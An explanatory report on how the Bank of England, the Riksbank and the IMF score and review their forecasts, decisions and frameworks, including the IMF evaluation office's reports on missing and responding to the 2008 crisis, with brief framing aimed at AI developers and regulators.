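# How central banks and the IMF review their own forecasts and policy frameworks, and what AI developers and regulators could take from it

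## Why economic institutions review their own judgement, and how a forecast is scored

A central bank manages a country's money. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. When the bank raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has about 190 member countries, monitors their economies, publishes forecasts for them and lends to governments that are running out of the foreign currency they need to pay bills abroad.

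Central banks and the IMF both act on forecasts, and both have at times been badly wrong. They have also built unusually formal ways of reviewing their errors, through permanent evaluation offices, scheduled strategy reviews, reports by outsiders and published records of past misses. AI developers and their regulators now have to make similar judgements about dangers that have rarely or never occurred, and they have much less practice at reviewing those judgements.

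### Why policy needs a forecast

A change in interest rates has its main effect on inflation after a couple of years, according to *Evaluating monetary policy*, a 2009 speech by Svensson, then on the board of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. If a central bank waited for high inflation to show up in the statistics before raising its rate, the increase would have its main effect about two years late. The IMF faces a similar difficulty when it lends, because it has to judge whether the borrower will be able to repay several years later, which depends on future growth, tax revenue and debt.

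The Bank of England's forecast combines models with human judgement. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff use statistical models to extend recent data over roughly the first two quarters. For the rest of the three-year forecast, they use COMPASS, a system of equations describing how households, firms and policymakers respond to one another, along with specialised models for things COMPASS handles poorly, such as the labour market. Staff and the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets the Bank's interest rate, then adjust the result by judgement, for example to account for an announcement too recent to appear in the data or a model whose forecasts are usually too low.

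A more elaborate model would not remove the need to review judgement. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, points out that forecasters can estimate each added parameter wrongly, and that very simple forecasts are often hard to beat over long periods. She favours combining several models with expert judgement, provided that forecasters write down why they made each adjustment. The Bank of England commissioned *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) from Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, who worried that ad hoc adjustments can hide a fault in the underlying model. Without a written reason, a reviewer who finds an error cannot tell whether it came from the model or from the committee's judgement.

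Central banks also have a political reason to review their own judgement. Independent central banks hold a great deal of power that voters cannot directly withdraw, and Svensson argued that in a democracy only regular evaluation keeps such power legitimate. By 2009 a committee of the Swedish parliament was evaluating monetary policy every year and had decided to bring in outside experts every fourth year. Accountability is a reason to review any powerful public body, but review is especially important for these institutions because experience corrects their mistakes slowly.

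### Why rare crises teach slowly

Suppose one forecaster, Anna, puts the chance of a financial crisis in any year at 2 percent, and another, Ben, puts it at 10 percent. The difference matters a great deal for policy, since Anna expects a crisis about every fifty years and Ben expects one about every ten. Five years then pass without a crisis. The probability of that was 0.98^5, or 0.90, if Anna is right, and 0.90^5, or 0.59, if Ben is right. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours Anna's view over Ben's. Here it is only about 1.5, so an observer who started out undecided should now be about 60 percent confident in Anna's view.

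Twenty calm years are stronger evidence. The two probabilities are then 0.67 and 0.12, a ratio of about 5.5, so the same observer should be about 85 percent confident. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 36 calm years, which is most of a career.

If a crisis then arrives in year twenty-one, the ratio falls from 5.5 to about 1.1, because Ben gave that event five times the probability that Anna did. The twenty-one-year record then barely favours one estimate over the other, even though it includes a crisis and the estimates differ by a factor of five.

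The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that each year is independent of the last. Banks, markets and regulations change, so evidence from twenty years ago concerns a somewhat different economy. The IMF can pool the experience of many countries, which helps, but crises spread across borders, so a dozen in one year may provide only as much evidence as one.

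Calm years also distort reputations. Even if Ben is right, a five-year period is more likely than not to pass without a crisis, and he will look like an alarmist throughout. An institution that promotes people for having been right so far will tend to promote Anna.

Inflation forecasts, by contrast, can be scored every quarter if a bank publishes them quarterly, but there is less to learn from the scores than their number suggests. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the Bank of England's report, uses 39 scores for one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 2015 to 2025. Two three-year forecasts made a quarter apart share eleven of their twelve quarters, so one surprise throws off both. Most quarters are also calm, so a long record of small misses is good evidence of skill in ordinary times but weak evidence of anything else. The Bank's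 typical one-year-ahead miss on inflation rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25.

So an institution that only counts hits and misses will learn too little and too late. To learn more from each miss, it has to work out where the error came from and whether anyone could have avoided it.

### Measuring the size and direction of errors

The raw material is the forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast:

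e = y − f

Here y is what happened and f is what the forecaster had predicted for that period. A positive error means that the forecast was too low. Over N forecasts, two summaries do most of the work:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the size of a typical miss, whatever its direction. Because it squares each error before averaging, one miss of 4 points counts as much as sixteen misses of 1 point. Bias is the average error with the signs kept, so misses in opposite directions cancel, leaving any tendency to forecast too high or too low.

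An invented record of eight yearly inflation forecasts, in percent, shows how the two behave when one large shock arrives.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 8.3 | +6.0 | 36.00 |
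| 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The squared errors add up to 36.28. Dividing by eight and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 2.13 points. The errors add up to 6.0, so the bias is +0.75. Without year 7, the RMSE drops to 0.20 and the bias to zero. Neither set of figures describes this forecaster well, because no year had a miss of 2.13 points, and the 0.20 leaves out the only year that seriously tested the forecaster.

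The usual test for bias compares a forecaster's average error with its standard error, which measures how far chance alone could have moved that average. Statisticians normally want the average to be roughly twice the standard error before they speak of bias. Here both are about 0.75, so the first forecaster may just have had bad luck. A second forecaster might be too low by 0.4 and 0.6 points in alternate years. The RMSE would be only 0.51, a quarter of the first forecaster's, but the average error of +0.5 would be far more than twice its standard error of about 0.04. Adding 0.5 points to each forecast would remove this bias.

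Unlike the shock in the table, real shocks usually affect more than one row. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), from the body that forecasts Britain's public finances, still attributes much of its error for 2024–25 to the energy shock of 2022. A single shock can push errors in the same direction for several years, which looks like bias. The Bank of England makes this point in its own defence. The point is fair, but a biased forecaster could say the same, so distinguishing the effect of a shock from bias takes evidence from outside the error record.

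### Whether the forecaster used what was known

A forecast is efficient if nobody could have improved it with the information available when it was made. This is the measure closest to a judgement of competence, and also the hardest to apply, because no reviewer can list everything that a forecaster could have known. Abiry and colleagues therefore start with the one body of information that the forecaster certainly had, which is the forecaster's own past forecasts. One test fits a line through the record:

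outcome = a + b × forecast + a random remainder

For an efficient forecaster, a is 0 and b is 1. If b were 0.5, outcomes would on average have moved only half as far as the forecasts, and the forecaster could have been more accurate by predicting smaller swings.

Another test looks at revisions, the changes a forecaster makes to the prediction for the same quarter as it draws nearer:

error = a + b × latest revision + a random remainder

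If b is 0.5, then when the bank raised its inflation forecast by 1 point, inflation exceeded the new forecast by another half point on average. The bank revised in the right direction but not far enough. A negative b would mean that it overreacted to news. If past revisions predict later ones, that also suggests that the forecaster takes in bad news gradually.

Other tests check whether one part of a forecast could have corrected another. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast whenever the same document predicts fast wage growth, the forecaster has probably underestimated the link between wages and prices. All of these tests rely on hindsight. Coroneo notes that when the structure of the economy changes, forecasts that were reasonable at the time can look inefficient afterwards, because the reviewer fits a line to data that include years the forecaster had not yet seen.

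### Which data, and compared with whom

The figures used to score a forecast can change. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of economic growth within weeks and revise it for years, though official UK inflation figures stay as first published. Abiry and colleagues score forecasts against the figures available about three years after the first release, which are closer to the truth. However, definitions may have changed by then, and forecasters are marked down for data errors that statisticians had not yet found when the forecast was made. The Bank's near-term growth forecasts look much better against first releases than against the later figures.

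Since some periods are harder to forecast than others, an RMSE means little until there is another one beside it. Reviewers use rivals such as a "random walk", which predicts that the next value will equal the last, as well as more complex statistical models, COMPASS without human adjustment, and surveys of outside forecasters. A rival model has to work with real-time data, meaning only the figures that existed on the day of the original forecast. Otherwise it wins by knowing the future. The comparison is then a ratio:

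relative RMSE = rival's RMSE / institution's RMSE

Above 1, the institution did better. A further calculation, the Diebold–Mariano test, estimates whether a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The Bank argues that such comparisons control for turbulent times, because the same shocks hit every forecaster. That is true, but a large shared shock can also hide differences in skill, as the invented record shows. Over all eight years, a rival who predicts 2.0 percent every year without looking at any data has an RMSE of 2.27 against 2.13, a ratio of 1.06, so the two seem almost equally good. Without year 7, the figures are 0.44 and 0.20, and the ratio is 2.2. A ratio near 1 over a period that includes a crisis is therefore weak evidence in either direction. It also doesn't show whether the whole profession missed something it should have seen.

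### What the forecaster took as given

Scoring a forecast is harder when the forecaster's own actions affect the outcome. When a central bank says "inflation will be 2.3 percent next year", it usually means that this will happen if interest rates, energy prices and government spending follow certain paths. This is a conditional forecast, and the paths are its conditioning assumptions. Most people hear it as a plain prediction. The Bank of England takes its interest-rate path from financial markets, its energy prices largely from futures contracts, and its tax and spending figures from announced government policy.

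Committee members need not believe in these paths. They have a particular reason not to use their own view of interest rates, since the public might read it as a promise. A bank can assume that its rate will stay constant, adopt the path that markets expect, or publish the path it expects to follow. The Riksbank has done all three, the last since February 2007. Market expectations can be unreliable. Coroneo shows that markets expected the Bank of England to raise rates in 2010–11, but it did not.

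Assumptions taken from different places can also contradict one another. If investors expect the government to spend more than it has announced, they will expect higher interest rates too. The Bank then includes the higher rates in its forecast without the extra spending that explains them, and predicts growth that is too weak. The forecast is wrong in a predictable direction even though nobody has made a mistake in economics. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, therefore warn that conditional forecasts are a challenge for any method that simply compares forecasts with outcomes.

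### Taking an error apart

The remedy is to rerun the old forecast, replacing its assumptions with what actually happened. In the invented record, for example, the bank predicted 2.3 percent inflation for year 7, but the actual rate was 8.3 percent, an error of 6.0 points. The forecast assumed flat energy prices and a low interest rate, but energy prices doubled and the bank raised its rate sharply.

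1. The reviewer retrieves the forecast as it stood, with its model, data, assumed paths and judgemental adjustments, and checks that it still produces 2.3.
2. The reviewer puts in the energy prices that actually occurred and changes nothing else. Say the model now gives 6.8. Energy accounts for +4.5 points of the error.
3. Next comes the actual path of interest rates, which was higher than assumed and so pulls inflation down, to 6.3. Interest rates account for −0.5.
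4. The reviewer compares this last figure with the outcome. Inflation was 8.3, so 2.0 points remain that the conditioning assumptions cannot explain.

As a formula, with r for the rerun forecast:

y − f = (r − f) + (y − r), or here 6.0 = 4.0 + 2.0

A reviewer can learn most from the remaining 2.0 points of error. If the committee kept a record of its adjustments, the reviewer can undo those as well. Suppose members had lowered the model's figure by half a point because they thought it was too high. Reversing that cut raises the rerun forecast to 6.8, so judgement accounts for 0.5 points of the error. The other 1.5 points come from faults in the model or from shocks that were not among the assumptions, such as a shortage of workers, and the reviewer cannot separate those two by arithmetic.

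Abiry and colleagues applied this method to the Bank's August 2021 forecast and attributed more than two-thirds of its largest inflation miss to conditioning assumptions. As they acknowledge, this figure depends on the model used for the rerun. A model that understates the effect of energy costs on wages will attribute too little of the miss to energy and leave too much unexplained. The result also depends on whether the reviewer uses the old model or a newer one. Rerunning the old model shows what the bank would have published had it known the price of gas, while using a model that staff have since improved shows how much energy can explain given everything learnt afterwards, which may be a good deal more. The Bank has published exercises of both kinds.

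A separate problem is that the rerun counts interest rates as news from outside the bank, even though the bank set them itself, largely in response to the inflation it had failed to foresee.

Decomposing a forecast error identifies its sources but does not settle who is to blame. A central bank can still be responsible for the share due to assumptions, because it chose them. The Bank of England based its path for energy prices on futures prices until August 2019, then assumed that prices would stay where they were, then went back to futures in November 2022. A bank may be unable to predict a war and still be at fault for having prepared only one path for the price of gas.

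### The forecast, the decision and the framework

A central bank's job is to set policy, and it can do that well even when its forecast is poor. A bank might expect inflation of 2 percent but think that a burst of high inflation would do far more harm than a slight slowdown. It therefore raises its rate a little as insurance, a practice that Bernanke describes as risk management. If inflation then reaches 5 percent, the decision was right even though the forecast was poor. If another bank correctly forecasts 5 percent but leaves its rate alone, hoping that the problem will pass, its forecasters deserve praise but its committee does not.

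Luck also makes it hard to judge a decision by its outcome. Svensson observed that an unexpected shock can push inflation onto its target after a wrong decision, or away from it after a right one. Similarly, if the IMF predicts a crisis and the government prevents it, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

Svensson's answer was to judge decisions *ex ante*, on what the policymakers knew at the time, and only secondarily *ex post*, with hindsight. The reviewer first checks that the bank's forecasts are normally of decent quality, then uses the forecasts from the day of the decision to compare the chosen interest-rate path with alternatives. For each path, the reviewer adds up the squared gaps between forecast inflation and its target and, separately, those between economic activity and its normal level. If another path would have made one total smaller without making the other larger, the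 bank chose badly on its own evidence. When Svensson tried this on Riksbank decisions from February 2008 and February 2009, the chosen path beat the published alternatives on both counts, though he conceded that a better path might exist among those that nobody had calculated. The method depends heavily on the preliminary check, because almost any decision looks sensible when judged against complacent forecasts.

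The Bank of England tells readers of its 2026 report not to conclude from its forecast errors that the MPC set interest rates wrongly, given what it knew. This is logically correct, but small errors would not show that the committee had set rates well either, so decisions need a separate review.

A policy framework is the set of goals and the strategy that a central bank says will guide its individual decisions. Suppose a bank has promised not to raise its rate until unemployment has fallen to a certain level. Even if its forecasts are good and each decision follows from the promise, it can act too late because the promise was a mistake. There is also less evidence for judging frameworks than for judging forecasts or decisions. The Bank of England produces four sets of forecasts a year and takes eight interest-rate decisions, but a framework can stand for five years or more and face only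 one serious test in that time. A reviewer may therefore have only one episode to study, and has to argue about what a different strategy would have done in it.

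## The IMF's evaluation office and its report on the missed 2008 crisis

A reviewer with only one crisis to study needs access to internal papers and the people who wrote them. At the IMF, the Independent Evaluation Office has that access. This report calls it the IMF evaluation office, because the Bank of England has an office of the same name. In 2011 the IMF evaluation office published its explanation of why the IMF had not warned its members before the 2008 financial crisis, the worst since the 1930s.

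### How the office works

The IMF was slow to accept independent evaluation. In January 1993 its Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, discussed a staff task force's proposal for an evaluation office. The task force called the proposed office independent but wanted the Managing Director, who runs the IMF, to appoint its head, according to the evaluation office's account of its own origins. The office did not open until 2001. Board members had worried that evaluators would disturb delicate loan negotiations, according to the office's *The IEO among its Peers*.

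The IMF's Board appoints the director of the evaluation office. The office's *Terms of Reference for the Independent Evaluation Office* (2015) allow a single six-year term, which the Board can extend by at most a year. They also bar the director from joining the regular IMF staff afterwards, so a director cannot hope for a job from the people under evaluation. Most full-time evaluators must come from outside the IMF. The IMF funds the office, but the Board approves the office's budget separately from the one that management controls. The office spent $7.18 million in the 2025 financial year and has 18 posts, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

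The IMF evaluation office's *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025) requires IMF staff to hand over the documents that evaluators request, with three exceptions. The first two are legally privileged advice and personal information about employees. The third is management's "zone of privacy", which covers confidential communications within the offices of the Managing Director and deputies, and between them and people outside the IMF. If a finance minister telephoned the Managing Director to get a criticism softened, a note of the call would probably fall inside that zone, so evaluators have to study political pressure mainly through interviews. Their powers are stronger there, because staff must accept a request for an interview and evaluators send it directly, without telling management.

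The director chooses topics after consulting the Board, management, governments and outside groups. The director must weigh a topic's importance to members, the IMF's current priorities and the balance between types of country. Evaluations have taken about 23 months on average over the past decade. The office must avoid interfering with current operations, including loan programmes, so it has mostly studied decisions that nobody could change any more. The 2025 policy allows earlier evaluations, while the policy under review is still running.

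Staff comment on each draft, though the evaluators need not accept the comments. The Managing Director then replies in writing, the Board discusses the evaluation, and its chair records which recommendations the Board endorses. The IMF normally publishes all of this together. Management has six months after the Board's discussion to present a plan for carrying out the endorsed recommendations.

The office's weak point is its dependence on the Board, which can dismiss the director at any time and, in exceptional circumstances, withhold a report. The Board also monitors IMF members and approves all the IMF's loans. In the *Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation*, IMF management cited these roles as a reason for keeping the office at a strict distance from the Board. Management has an interest in making this argument, but it is a good argument because the office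 also evaluates the Board.

### What the evaluators examined

The IMF calls its monitoring "surveillance". Staff visit each member country and write a report on its economy, which the Board discusses. Twice a year the IMF also publishes the *World Economic Outlook*, on growth and inflation, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, on banks and markets. The IMF evaluation office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers surveillance of 39 countries and the European Union, mainly from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators read internal and published documents and interviewed government officials, Board members, and current and former staff. They also used a survey that one of the IMF's regional departments had given its own staff in October 2009. The countries that department covered were among the worst hit.

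The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile and had told its members about them, not whether it had predicted the crisis or its date. They used hindsight openly, explaining that they wanted to learn from the episode more than to hold anyone to account.

The evaluators treated agreement between sources as confirmation and discarded outlying views unless they found further support for them. This is common practice in evaluation, but it is awkward here because their main complaint about the IMF was that it had ignored outlying views. By 2009 everyone they interviewed had also lived through the same crisis and read many of the same explanations of it, which made their agreement weaker evidence.

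### What the IMF told its members

American house prices peaked in mid-2006, and by early 2007 many subprime borrowers, who had weak credit histories, were defaulting. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, and the IMF believed that this had spread the risk widely enough to protect the banks. In April 2006 the IMF noted in its two flagship publications that the share of unconventional mortgages was rising, but concluded that a weaker housing market would probably do the financial sector little harm. Its annual staff report on the United States did not analyse subprime lending until July 2007, more than six months after the trouble had surfaced, and the staff still expected a soft landing.

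The IMF worried most about heavy US borrowing from abroad and the risk that foreign investors might suddenly sell their dollars. During the crisis, investors bought dollars for safety. The IMF had repeatedly asked to examine the American financial system in depth, but the US authorities refused. Meanwhile, it criticised German and Canadian banks for earning less than their international rivals, and urged reforms to remove obstacles that later partly protected those countries from the crisis.

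Britain did accept an in-depth examination, but the findings raise doubts about how much a similar examination of the United States would have achieved. In February 2006 IMF staff noted that British banks were relying more on borrowing from markets, that their loan quality was deteriorating and that subprime lending was growing. They still concluded that the banking system was among the strongest in the advanced economies. They worried that house prices might fall, but only because households would then spend less. In the second half of 2007 the Bank of England had to provide emergency support to Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on borrowing from markets.

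Iceland's banks had grown from about 100 percent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. In its 2007 report, the IMF mentioned their size but called the country's prospects "enviable" and the banks well placed to withstand shocks. One Board member objected that Iceland was working like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The IMF then left Iceland without a mission chief, the economist who leads work on a country, for about six months. In August 2008, shortly before the banks collapsed, IMF staff reported in one document that the banking system appeared resilient and warned in another that the economy could face severe financial strain.

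Banerji (2010), a background paper for the evaluation, found that the IMF was as optimistic in its confidential sessions as it was in public. As late as July 2007, staff at one of these sessions raised their forecast for world growth. The IMF was not warning governments in private while reassuring the public to avoid a panic.

### The causes the evaluators named

Groupthink is the tendency of close-knit, similar people to reason from shared assumptions without questioning them. IMF staff were mostly macroeconomists, who study whole economies, and their standard models barely represented banks. The evaluators found that the staff shared the assumptions that markets would keep banks in order and that a major crisis was unlikely in a rich country with sophisticated markets.

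The evaluators also suspected confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what fits one's expectations. For example, the IMF advised the United States to cut its budget deficit so that it would borrow less from abroad. It kept giving this advice even after one of its own departments showed in 2006 that American borrowing from abroad had closely followed the saving and investment of households and had little connection with the budget.

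Staff also deferred to large members. They assumed that the central banks in Washington and London, which had confidential data and many well-qualified economists, understood their countries' banks better than IMF staff could. The evaluators called this intellectual capture. Staff also expected management to side with a powerful government in a dispute. "You're owned by these governments", one of them told the evaluators. Staff reported no open pressure from the United States, but officials in some other large advanced economies did press them to tone down criticism. The unit that covered both Ireland and Britain warned that an overheated property market threatened Irish banks but did not raise the same concern about British banks.

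Departments did not share their analysis. Several issues of the *Global Financial Stability Report* contained warnings about complacent investors and poorly understood financial products, but almost half of the economists in regional departments who answered another survey said they seldom or never used the publication. In 2006 a team of IMF financial experts described how falling American house prices could harm banks and other institutions abroad that held mortgage securities, but nobody followed up on it. Departments reviewed one another's drafts, but only after the authors had made up their minds. In the 2009 survey, only a fifth of respondents thought that country teams learned enough from each other.

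Finally, staff had little reason to voice dissent. Several senior staff members felt that strong disagreement could "ruin one's career", whereas nobody suffered for a conventional view that turned out to be wrong. Just under half of the economists surveyed in 2009 agreed that their ideas were listened to. In rare cases governments asked the IMF to replace a mission chief, and staff across the institution knew about it. The evidence for this cause is largely testimony, and people who missed a crisis may prefer to remember being afraid to speak, even if they had no concerns to raise at the time.

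### The replies

The evaluators wanted the Board or management to hear regularly from outside critics, and management to set up a unit to study unlikely but severe risks. They also wanted the IMF to hire more people with financial market experience and to lean towards emphasising dangers. The Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the failure "a humbling fact" and broadly endorsed these ideas. The Board also broadly agreed, though a number of directors saw no need for the new unit because the IMF had already started similar work.

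Staff broadly accepted the recommendations but disputed much of the reasoning behind them. In the IMF's *Staff Response* (2011), they called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that they had considered contrary views but wrongly judged them weaker than the mainstream evidence, and that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. The evaluators' own examples of people who had foreseen it were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, so hiring a more varied staff might not have helped. Staff also thought the evaluators had been too quick to dismiss the lack of data as an explanation, since nobody outside the banks could see where much of the risk lay.

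### Would a less conformist institution have seen it?

The objection to "groupthink" as an explanation is strong. People may have agreed because they suppressed their doubts, or because they all weighed the same poor evidence and reached the same wrong conclusion. One way to tell which happened is to look for doubts and see what became of them.

People at the IMF voiced plenty of doubts before the crisis. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a conference organised by the Federal Reserve that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another. The IMF put his speech on its website but did not change its work programme. In 2006 most of the staff who reviewed the *Global Financial Stability Report*, along with management and many Board members, were unconvinced by its conclusion that innovation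 had made the financial system more resilient. This suggests that people at the IMF did not all think alike. The evidence better supports the narrower diagnosis that nobody had to answer the doubts or investigate them further.

Deference is also only a partial explanation. It could explain why the IMF treated Britain and Ireland differently, but it poorly explains the case of Iceland, a country of about 300,000 people with little power over anyone's career in Washington. Even in Ireland, IMF staff concluded in mid-2006 that the outlook for the financial system was positive. A poor understanding of banks explains all of these cases.

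The best evidence that the IMF could have done better comes from its own work on poorer countries. Since 2001 it had regularly screened emerging economies for signs of crisis in its Vulnerability Exercise. Using data from September 2007, staff rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. Some senior staff and Board members had proposed in 2003–04 that the exercise include rich countries, but the IMF did not add them. Some senior staff later explained that it would have been uncomfortable to tell those countries' governments about it.

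The IMF's culture was the same in its work on advanced and emerging economies. A 1995 review of its work on Mexico had already found that this culture discouraged frank discussion of risks, and a 2005 review had criticised the barriers between departments. But staff working on emerging economies had a routine that made them look for signs of trouble, and they remembered recent crises in those countries.

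This comparison is limited because a screening exercise that marks enough countries as vulnerable will catch nearly every crisis, so its value also depends on how many of the marked countries had no crisis. In 2009 staff built a version for rich countries, ran it on data from 2006 and found that it marked the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. The evaluators acknowledged that staff had designed it knowing what had happened.

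Most outsiders missed the crisis, and officials in member countries readily admitted that they had too. Newspapers across America were writing about a housing bubble by mid-2006, but most people did not see that a fall in house prices could bring down large banks. The IMF was unusually well placed to see this because it studied banks and housing markets in dozens of countries.

Picking the right warning would still have been difficult. The evaluators listed analysts who turned out to be right, but they did not count those who had predicted other disasters with equal confidence, such as the collapse of the dollar that worried the IMF. A more open-minded IMF in 2006 would have listened to Rajan, but it would have had to listen to the others as well.

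The evaluators have the stronger argument about whether a lack of data explains why the IMF missed the crisis. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, without having gained access to more data. More importantly, if staff could not see who held the risk from American mortgages, they had no grounds for declaring the banks sound.

Staff also objected that an institution that warns more readily will raise more false alarms, and that members will stop listening as a result. To see how serious this could be, suppose the IMF watches 25 financial centres for 20 years, making 500 yearly judgements, and a crisis follows 20 of them.

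| | Crises with a warning | Crises missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious IMF | 2 | 18 | 10 | 1 in 6 |
| Bolder IMF | 12 | 8 | 96 | 1 in 9 |

The bolder IMF catches six times as many crises, but eight out of nine of its warnings are false. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how governments respond. A false alarm may do little harm compared with a crisis if governments make banks hold more capital, but a great deal if they cut public spending during a slump.

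A less conformist IMF could have told members that nobody knew how safe the large banks were, and could have stopped recommending the American and British approach to other countries. It probably would not have predicted the events of 2008. It is also doubtful that governments would have acted on its warnings. The United States had refused an examination, and senior officials in some advanced economies called the $1 trillion estimate alarmist five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

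### The 2014 evaluation of the crisis response

The office next examined the IMF's response once the crisis had begun, in *IMF Response to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2014), which covers September 2008 to 2013 but leaves the loans to Greece and other euro-area countries to a separate evaluation. The evaluators praised the lending. The IMF had lent almost nothing on ordinary terms before the crisis but lent about $400 billion in 2008–13, and its programmes reflected many lessons from earlier crises.

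The evaluators were less impressed by the IMF's warnings. The IMF had by then extended the Vulnerability Exercise to rich countries and added a twice-yearly Early Warning Exercise on unlikely but severe risks. Government officials supported both, but told the evaluators that there were now more exercises than they could absorb and that they still wanted earlier and clearer warnings of recent dangers. The evaluators recommended consolidating the exercises and concentrating financial surveillance on the five to seven financial centres that matter most to the world economy, assessing each one every year. More analysis had evidently not been enough, as one would expect if the earlier problem was partly how the IMF used the analysis it already had.

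The sharpest criticism concerned government budgets. In 2008–09 the IMF called for governments to support their economies with extra spending or lower taxes, and the evaluators judged this advice timely and influential. In 2010–11 it endorsed a turn towards reducing deficits in some of the largest advanced economies, which the evaluators judged premature. They found that combining tighter budgets with very low interest rates was not fully effective in promoting recovery and worsened the side effects on other countries. The IMF gave this advice because it feared fiscal crises, in which investors lose confidence that a government can pay its debts. It therefore gave too much weight to a rare disaster, the opposite of its mistake before 2008.

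Christine Lagarde, Managing Director since 2011, rejected part of this assessment in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2014), arguing that the evaluators had left out relevant context. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, described her rejection as strong in *IEO report criticises IMF policy recommendations* (2014). According to the IMF evaluation office's *IEO Response to the Statement by the Managing Director* (2014), both sides agreed that the advice had been premature in hindsight. They still disagreed about how far conditions at the time had justified it, which is the *ex ante* test that Svensson proposed for interest-rate decisions.

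Strauss-Kahn had taken office in November 2007, at the very end of the period that the 2011 evaluation covered, so he was answering mostly for his predecessors. Lagarde was answering partly for advice given under her own leadership. Two replies are too few to establish a pattern, but they differ as we would expect if managers find it easier to accept criticism of someone else's decisions.

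## The IMF's forecasts, in ordinary years and in crisis lending

Lagarde and the evaluators disagreed about what the IMF could reasonably have known in 2010, when it endorsed deficit cuts. Its growth forecasts incorporated much of what it believed about the effects of those cuts. The IMF publishes these forecasts for nearly all its members in the *World Economic Outlook*. It also uses them to advise governments and to judge whether a country in crisis can repay a loan, a judgment in which the IMF has a stake.

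### From the country desk to the *World Economic Outlook*

For *IMF Forecasts* (2014), the IMF's evaluation office first had to find out how the IMF made its forecasts, which took considerable time because nobody had written a full description.

A forecasting round took three to four months. The IMF's regional and specialist departments first met to compare their views on the large economies, commodity prices and financial markets, using a model of the world economy. The Research Department then sent a common set of global assumptions to the desk economist responsible for each country.

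Desk economists mostly worked in spreadsheets whose cells were linked by accounting rules. For example, a country that spends more abroad than it earns there has to borrow the difference, sell assets or draw on its reserves, so if the economist raised the forecast for imports, another figure had to change too. These rules rule out forecasts that don't add up, but they don't determine how fast the economy will grow. To forecast growth, desk economists relied heavily on their own judgement and on the government's forecasts. Statistical models mattered more for rich countries, which have better data.

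The regional department reviewed each forecast, and the Research Department then checked whether the forecasts were consistent with one another. One country's exports are another's imports, so if the desks collectively predicted that almost every country would run a surplus with the rest of the world, some of them had to revise their forecasts. The Executive Board saw the results twice before publication but did not endorse them, so they remained the staff's own views.

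The evaluators also surveyed central banks and finance ministries in 187 member countries, and more than two-thirds of the countries replied. Most officials thought the forecasts were free of political influence. Three-quarters said the growth forecasts for their own country were about right, 18 percent said they were consistently too low, and 6 percent said they were consistently too high. Only half of the analysts surveyed at global financial institutions chose "about right". Yet none of the senior officials the evaluators interviewed, who came from 17 countries, claimed to know well how the IMF made its forecasts.

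### Little bias, if recessions are left out

The evaluators tested forecasts from 1990 to 2011 for bias, efficiency and accuracy. Their chapter *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* gives the median error, the one in the middle when all the errors are lined up by size. A negative error means that the forecast was optimistic. These are the median errors, in percentage points, for forecasts made each spring of the following year's growth:

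| Countries | All years | Recession years | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | −0.29 | −6.27 | 0.00 |
| Advanced | −0.30 | −4.14 | 0.00 |
| Emerging and developing | −0.04 | −6.50 | +0.30 |
| Low-income | −0.50 | −7.03 | −0.11 |
| With IMF programmes | −0.43 | −7.03 | −0.07 |

The evaluators concluded that the IMF had no consistent institutional bias and that its optimism came mainly from failing to foresee recessions. This describes the record accurately, but leaving out recessions makes the forecasts look better than they were. Nobody knows in advance which years will be recessions, so a forecaster who wants to be right on average has to forecast slightly too low in good years to make up for the bad ones. If one year in eight brings a recession and an error of −6 points, errors in the other seven must average about +0.9 to offset it. The IMF's typical error in non-recession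 years was close to zero, which suggests that its forecasts were too high on average, although the comparison is rough because the table reports medians rather than averages.

The IMF could reasonably answer that a central forecast describes the most likely outcome, which is seldom a recession. By that definition, it can be right to forecast 3 percent growth even when there is a one-in-eight chance of a slump. But someone who uses that 3 percent to work out how much a government can afford to borrow will, on average, let it borrow too much.

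The evaluators found that the IMF's forecasts for the United States, Germany and China helped to predict its errors for other countries, so desk economists had not made full use of information their colleagues already had. The IMF was about as accurate as Consensus Economics, a firm that averages private forecasts. The IMF's autumn forecasts were slightly more accurate than the September consensus and slightly less accurate than the October one.

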